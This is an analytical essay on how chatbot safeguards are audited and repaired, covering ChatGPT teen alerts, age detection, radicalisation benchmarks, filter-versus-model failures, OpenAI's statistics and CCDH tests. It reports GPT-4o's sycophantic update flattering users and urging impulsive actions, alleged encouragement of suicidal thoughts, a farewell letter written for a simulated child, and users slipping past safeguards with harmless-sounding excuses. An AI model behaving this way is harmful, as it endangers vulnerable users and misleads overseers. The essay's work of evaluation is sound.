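Parents who link their account to a teenager's are supposed to get an alert in some high-risk situations. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour at a time, and received no alerts. The testing produced four alerts in total, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

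OpenAI says that linking two accounts can take several hours, and that much of the testing took place before the linking had finished. That would also explain why only older accounts produced alerts, because an account with weeks of history has probably been linked for longer. But Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts, which OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover. A more conclusive test would link new accounts, wait a few days and only then mention a crisis. Under either explanation, a family that links accounts during an emergency may be unprotected for several hours.

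The two sides also disagree about age detection. Over a week, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, giving increasingly obvious signs that the user was a child and eventually stating that they were 13. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. The company says it deliberately relies on several signals and may need up to two weeks, during which it applies some extra protections. The test shows that a child can spend at least a week without the full protections, which is a long time for someone in crisis, but it doesn't show that the system would still have failed after two weeks.

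Some of the dispute is about what the product should do. Teenagers can leave the tutoring mode during study hours set by a parent. The institute counted this as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that it was intentional. An auditor and a company can agree on every observation and still disagree about how many of them are faults, so a total is hard to use without the auditor's criteria.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has full editorial control. Its verdict in this case went against a funder, so leniency seems a less pressing concern than the questions about method.

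### Grievances and radicalisation

The violence tests so far concern people who already have a plan. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the livestreamed 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques, wanted to test what chatbots do earlier, while someone's motivation is still forming. The foundation and its partner Digital Public Square introduce a benchmark for this in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice). Recent attacks whose perpetrators may have used chatbots partly prompted the work. The finished version, Elevate, covers 11 chatbots.

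Mackenzie Rice of the foundation explains the design in the interview *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026). In exploration scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot has to notice risks that justify a refusal or an incomplete answer. In expression scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it ideologically. A refusal is often a poor response to a grievance, so the expression scenarios test an ability that an ordinary blocking filter lacks.

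Human evaluators judge the conversations, and a chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of them fail it. Rice says the foundation did not require unanimity because, at this early stage, people disagree about where harm begins. The choice matters a great deal in borderline cases. If three judges each have an independent 60 percent chance of failing a conversation, a majority will fail it about 65 percent of the time, but all three will do so only about 22 percent of the time. The same chatbot could therefore record three times as many failures under a majority rule as under a unanimity rule. The foundation drew up its criteria in workshops with governments, civil society groups, researchers and the platforms themselves, so the companies had a say both before and after the test.

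*Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), also looks at how conversations develop. It assesses general-purpose and companion chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. ISD helped Anthropic test election information in 2024. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, which summarises a report on chatbots and radicalisation, reports that the chatbots did not consistently become more cautious as a user came nearer to doing harm. The main exception was Claude, which regularly calmed the conversation and suggested that users turn to people they trusted. The summary rightly notes that the study graded replies and did not measure whether anyone's behaviour changed. Elevate has the same limit, since its judges also grade conversations.

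### Why outsiders can seldom tell which layer failed

When a chatbot shows a harmful reply, the model wrote it and either every filter failed to block it or there was no filter. The user can't tell which from the text. A covert tester doesn't know the filter's score or threshold, or the deployer's instructions to the model.

It is easier to tell which safeguard acted when protection succeeds than when it fails. A refusal can come from either the model or a filter, but if a service removes text it has already displayed, something outside the model has almost certainly intervened. An account suspension suggests that the service was monitoring the user. Meta blocked the McGill conversation before it could start, probably with an input filter. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), the technical brief for the same audit, describes three layers of safety,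 only one of which is the model's training.

Invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Two services each receive 100 harmful requests and check the model's replies with an output filter.

| Outcome of 100 harmful requests | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses or answers safely | 80 | 96 |
| Model writes a harmful reply and the filter blocks it | 18 | 2 |
| User sees a harmful reply | 2 | 2 |

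Both services have an attack success rate of 2 percent, so an auditor who counts only the harmful replies that reach users would rate them equally. But A depends on its filter, which catches 90 percent of the harmful replies, while B has a well-trained model and a filter that catches only half. If someone found a way past both filters, the success rate would rise to 20 percent at A and 4 percent at B. Service A probably needs more safety training, and B would gain most from a better filter.

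An outsider could tell whether content moderation blocked a reply or the model itself refused if the two looked different. Companies could make this easy by labelling each stopped reply with the safeguard that stopped it, at least on accounts reserved for auditors. The labels would also help attackers, so there is good reason not to show them to everyone.

Finding out why a harmful reply got through takes more access. The auditor needs the filter scores for the test conversations, and the ability to run the same prompts under different conditions:

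| What the auditor runs | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The complete service | Harmful replies that users would see |
| The same model with the filters off | Harmful replies that training fails to prevent |
| The filters alone, on recorded harmful replies | Harmful replies that the filters miss |
| A version of the model without safety training, with the filters on | How much protection the filters give without that training |

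Companies have already given government testers access that ordinary users don't have. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the AI Security Institute on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to Claude and its classifiers. However, OpenAI's arrangement focused on biological misuse, while the testers who studied teenagers in distress had to use ordinary accounts.

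The teen audit could benefit from this kind of access. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, and the institute stresses that it is not a separate model. If the underlying model stayed the same, the fall in hotline referrals must have come from these additions. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and if teen accounts received a new model between the two rounds of testing, a change in training could also be responsible. OpenAI could find out by running the institute's prompts on one fixed model, with the teen settings on and then off.

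## Failures and repairs in live services: before-and-after evidence

Companies seldom publish tests that compare a service with and without a single safeguard. More often they find a fault in a live service, change several things at once and report that the service has improved. This makes it hard to tell whether harmful outputs fell, and even harder to tell which change was responsible. The best available evidence comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI, outside testers and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit have all described its faults in some detail.

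### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had, noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through testing.

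The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch. They said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this against the positive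 results, launched the update, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because people tend to like agreeable answers, and the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem in training. A model that has learned to please raters will also please the raters who test it, so failures in training and testing are correlated. Adding more users to the test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

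User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring of early use revealed the fault within days. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That is much faster than a quarterly audit, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day fault can reach many of them. A moderation filter would probably not have helped, because a flattering reply to an angry user may contain nothing that a filter forbids.

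A rollback is better causal evidence than most repairs. If a behaviour appears with an update and disappears when the company withdraws the update, few other explanations fit both events. But OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of sycophantic replies before, during or after the update, so the size of the effect is unknown. The rollback also reversed all the update's changes at once, so it can't show whether the thumbs-up signal caused the sycophancy.

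Nor did it restore a faultless model. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

In response, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, letting behaviour and personality problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and giving more weight to its expert testers. It also said it would let volunteers try a model early in some cases. It moved more slowly on the related problem of emotional reliance. In May 2025 it noted that its research on this was not yet part of release testing, and it did not announce until late October that it was adding such a test to the standard set.

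### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. He had used GPT-4o, but OpenAI released the model's sycophantic update two weeks after he died, so the update can't have played a part.

The case is ongoing, and no court has established the parents' claims. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to the complaint, a monitoring system scored his messages for self-harm content and flagged them repeatedly, but OpenAI did nothing about the flags. The parents also allege that, before launching GPT-4o, the company removed a safeguard that ended conversations when monitoring detected suicidal thoughts or planning.

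OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that he got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times over several months and still give dangerous replies at other times. A count of referrals, like the one California will soon require, would make the user look well protected.

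If the parents are right about the flags, the classifier detected the danger but its flags led to no action, so retraining it or lowering its threshold would have achieved nothing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, gives a different diagnosis. It describes two general weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards, without naming the case.

Parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. Classifiers also sometimes fail to block content because they underestimate its severity. If both failures happen in the same long conversation, the filter fails when users most need it to catch the model's mistakes.

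The post also says that a small team reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm other people. It describes no similar review for users at risk of harming themselves, and says OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By October, OpenAI (2025) was telling parents that it might notify them if its system and trained reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm. This repair addresses the gap the parents describe between flagging a risk and acting on it, but only for teenagers whose parents have linked their accounts.

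One death can't show how often safeguards fail or whether failures fell afterwards. The lawsuit may not have prompted the repairs, either. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which announced new parental controls a week after the lawsuit, says the work was already under way.

### The October 2025 update for users in distress

OpenAI published much more data about its next repair. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies to prompts about mental health, rating models' replies or advising on the general approach.

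According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), besides retraining the model, the company expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It reported that inadequate replies fell by 65 to 80 percent. A reply counted as inadequate if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good behaviour in these conversations. This category is broader than harmful replies, and might include a kind reply that left out a recommended step.

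The company measured the change in three ways:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in inadequate replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies the clinicians reviewed | 677 | 630 | 507 |
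| Compliant replies in automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons use the 15 August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The suicide figures for users include only explicit signs, while those for messages include both explicit and implicit signs. One person can appear in more than one column.

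#### What the live figures leave out

The 65 to 80 percent fall is the most relevant result because it concerns real users, but OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind it. A fall from 20 to 7 percent and a fall from 1 to 0.35 percent are both 65 percent reductions, but they leave people in crisis with very different levels of protection.

The effect on all traffic is small in either case. Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts make up 0.05 percent of the total. If one in ten replies to them was inadequate before the update, the update would have cut inadequate replies from 5 in 100,000 messages to fewer than 2. But 0.15 percent of weekly users was about 1.2 million people, so a change that barely affects the overall average can matter to many of them.

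Finding the relevant conversations is also difficult. If 50 of 100,000 messages showed suicidal signs, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the rest would find 45 real cases and about 100 false ones, so most flagged messages would be irrelevant. If OpenAI then improved the detector, the measured share of inadequate replies could change even though the chatbot had not. OpenAI makes a similar point about rare events and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

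The fall in inadequate replies about suicide also can't be used to measure the value of safety fine-tuning, because OpenAI credits it to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. If the company moved a conversation to a safer model, the user would benefit and the live rate would fall even if retraining had done nothing.

#### The automated tests and a rough control group

The automated tests compare two versions of one model on fixed prompts, so routing and changes in the user population can't explain the results. Their weakness is the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models handled badly, and ran them on the August version retrospectively. So the August scores were bound to be low. The same problem affects the attack prompts on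 which GPT-6 Astra improved so much.

OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its progress, much as it had when comparing safe completions with refusals.

The addendum also covers OpenAI's tests of nine categories that the update was not designed to improve, such as personal data, extremism and hate. These serve as a rough control group, because they should also have improved if the model had become safer overall between August and October.

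| Category | Safe replies, 15 August | Safe replies, 3 October | Fall in unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Average of nine other categories | 80.4% | 85.4% | 26% |

Replies on other subjects did improve, in eight of the nine categories. If unsafe replies about self-harm would have fallen by 26 percent anyway, that background trend accounts for more than half of the gain in both self-harm categories. This estimate is rough, because training on distress may also have made the model more careful about other subjects, in which case the comparison understates the update's effect. The background trend also varied widely, with replies on extremism getting slightly worse and unsafe sexual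 content falling by more than half.

Still, results on self-harm improved more than those on most other subjects in tests that OpenAI had not created for this update. This improvement is much less striking than the jump from 27 to 93 percent, but it is better evidence that the work on distress helped.

Neither document reports on false refusals, and this gap matters because the general rise in safety scores could reflect a more cautious model. The update also made the model slightly worse at factual questions, and its rate of invented answers on one test rose from 49 to 52 percent.

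#### The clinicians' verdict

The clinicians' ratings are the best check on OpenAI's automated graders, and they show a much smaller improvement. OpenAI said in August that the first version of GPT-5 reduced non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. If the October update cut the remainder by 65 percent, the total reduction from GPT-4o should be about 74 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found a 39 percent reduction for psychosis and mania.

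These figures are compatible, since the clinicians judged especially difficult conversations, on which any model improves less easily, and may have applied a stricter standard than the automated graders. But a deployer estimating how much better the new model handles a serious crisis would be safer assuming a reduction of around half than one of 65 to 80 percent.

The clinicians' results are also uncertain, because OpenAI gives only the percentage reductions. If the 677 replies were split evenly between the two models and 40 percent of GPT-4o's were undesirable, a 39 percent reduction would mean a drop from about 135 undesirable replies to 83, which is far more than chance would produce. If only 10 percent were undesirable, it would mean a drop from 34 to 21, which could plausibly be due to chance.

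Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each rejected half of all replies, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and 74 percent would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each rejected only a fifth, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance. This kind of disagreement usually makes a difference between two models harder to detect, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the new one is better. It does make it less clear which replies "comply" with good practice.

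OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and members of the same network wrote model answers for training and rated the results. The clinicians are not independent of OpenAI, though they are independent of the automated graders.

### The same measures in later releases

OpenAI added the new tests to its standard checks, so it should be possible to see whether the improvement lasted, but the measures keep changing.

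The system card for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, separates live measurements from offline tests. OpenAI uses live data to track how common a problem is and how users' behaviour changes. Its offline tests are closer to a worst case, and typically use very long conversations with undesired replies from past models inserted. These tests are sensible given the weakness OpenAI described in August 2025, but their scores can't be compared with the earlier 65 to 80 percent fall measured in live traffic. By August 2026, OpenAI had added simulated users who push the model towards bad replies about mental health, and its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

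Outsiders can't correct for these changes because they know little about the tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the GPT-5.1 card gives "vanishingly little detail" about the benchmarks' contents beyond the category names.

A comparison within a single card avoids some of this trouble because it uses the same test for both models. When OpenAI replaced its older voice model with GPT-Live-1, the share of safe replies rose from 89 to 96 percent for self-harm, stayed at 90 percent for mental health, and fell from 88 to 82 percent for emotional reliance. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that the older voice models handled badly, which should have favoured the new model, so the decline is probably real unless the test was too small to tell. Evidently, a repair in one product doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. The decline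 is not a general trend, since GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in the simulated mental health conversations.

To address risks that become clear only over several conversations, OpenAI also now gives the model what it calls safety summaries in cases that involve self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI compared replies with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference between them in everyday chats. This is a better design than a before-and-after comparison because the two sets of replies differ only in whether the model had the summaries.

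### Two reports on simulated children

Outside tests avoid having a company grade itself. CCDH, the advocacy group that tested ten chatbots on violence, has published two reports on ChatGPT and children, one before most of these repairs and one after. In the first, 53 percent of replies were harmful, and in the second, from November 2026, 41 percent were. These two figures are not enough to establish that ChatGPT improved.

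For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They first used them in the ChatGPT app, on accounts registered to three imaginary 13-year-olds. They then sent each prompt 20 times to GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer service and labelled the 1,200 replies by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The researchers judged that 638 of the replies could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and counted these as harmful.

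Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful reply, and those 36 did so 89 percent of the time. Whether a reply was harmful therefore depended almost entirely on the prompt, so repeating a prompt added little information. The 1,200 replies are about as informative as, at most, 80 replies to different prompts, which gives a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way.

The prompts also vary widely in how dangerous they are, from requests for help with a suicide plan or an extreme diet to questions about whether steroids make people taller or whether picking at skin slows healing. The developer service had no account showing that the user was 13, so the 53 percent figure describes how the model answers an unidentified person.

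The app did worse than the developer service, giving harmful replies to 45 of the 60 prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suspects that the app's hidden instructions made the model more compliant. Testers using the app could also follow up a refusal with a harmless-sounding excuse, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, this is a poor result for the combined safeguards, since a finished product for registered children should do better than the model on its own.

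CCDH ran another test after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, this time sending the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies (53 percent) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43 percent). The same figures appear in CCDH slides published by the EU site Better Internet for Kids (2026). If the replies were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about one time in six. Comparing the replies prompt by prompt might show whether the models differ in safety.

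This result appears to conflict with OpenAI's report that GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. Different standards could explain the discrepancy, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where older models refused, and CCDH may count some of those answers as harmful. The two findings also concern different situations, since one involves requests for information about self-harm and the other involves conversations with people in psychotic episodes.

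Test results also depend heavily on the prompts. CCDH found that 53 percent of GPT-4o's replies were harmful in one test and 43 percent in the next, although the model generation had not changed.

The 41 percent figure from CCDH's November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*, is hard to interpret. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the results without stating which model CCDH tested, how many prompts it used or how it graded the replies. The figure looks like progress compared with GPT-4o's 53 percent in *Fake Friend*, but looks like no change compared with the same model's 43 percent in the second test.

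Simple techniques for evading the safeguards raised the share of harmful replies to 82 percent. CCDH has no earlier figure that is directly comparable. The closest is from 2025, when 75 percent of prompts in the app produced a harmful reply, but those prompts came from three long conversations. It is therefore unclear whether the safeguards have become easier or harder to evade.

If the summary is accurate, *Safety Not Found* does show that serious failures were still easy to find more than a year after the repairs began. ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old, as it had in 2025. It also failed to notify parents in almost all the cases where CCDH thought it should have. The Youth AI Safety Institute had reported the same problem with new accounts a month earlier. OpenAI blamed a linking delay then, which might have affected CCDH's tests too.

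Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that 450 prompts in the institute's testing triggered two alerts. The failure rate should be based on the number of crises that warranted an alert, because a family needs one alert about a crisis, not one for every message. The result therefore does not show a failure rate of over 99 percent.

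Reports of a fault also have to reach someone who can repair it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of the company's channel for reporting harmful content. With only 20 reports, the true share that go unanswered could be as low as about 75 percent, and a company may act on a report without replying to it. But people who get no reply have little reason to report the next fault.

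### How to test a repair, or an audit

None of these cases was a randomised or staggered test of auditing. Users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring exposed the sycophantic update, and a family's lawsuit made the failures in long conversations public. Even if every repair worked as well as OpenAI reports, periodic audits would not deserve most of the credit. Testing played a clearer role in Anthropic's redesign of its weapons classifiers, because red-teamers found the weakness that the new design addressed. But Anthropic changed the guarded model at the same time, so the effect of the redesign is hard to separate from the effect of the new model.

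A company could test a repair much more convincingly by releasing it to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with the rest. Both groups would use the service in the same week, with the same news, detector and graders, so the repair would be the only systematic difference. OpenAI already runs A/B tests before its launches. A test of a repair would have to measure the harm itself, because in the GPT-4o case users' approval did not reveal the model's sycophancy.

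A controlled comparison would leave some people in crisis temporarily without a repair that the company believes in, but on a large service the delay could be very short. If the repair cut inadequate replies to suicidal messages from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, about 230 replies to such messages in each group, all to different users, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 0.05 percent of messages are suicidal, each group would need about 460,000 messages, much less than a day's traffic for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rollouts often take a day or two anyway, as the GPT-4o update did, so a company could randomise the order in which users receive a repair.

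Testing whether audits reduce harm is harder, because the changes that follow an audit usually affect every user, leaving no comparison group. A company could instead randomly choose which subjects or languages to audit. It might list 40 areas of risk, audit a random 20 in one quarter and repair the faults it finds, then have outside testers measure harmful replies in all 40. If the audited areas improved more than the others, the audits would be the likely reason. If repairs also improved unaudited areas, the test would understate the audits' effect. The company would still have to deal immediately with any serious fault found in the other 20.
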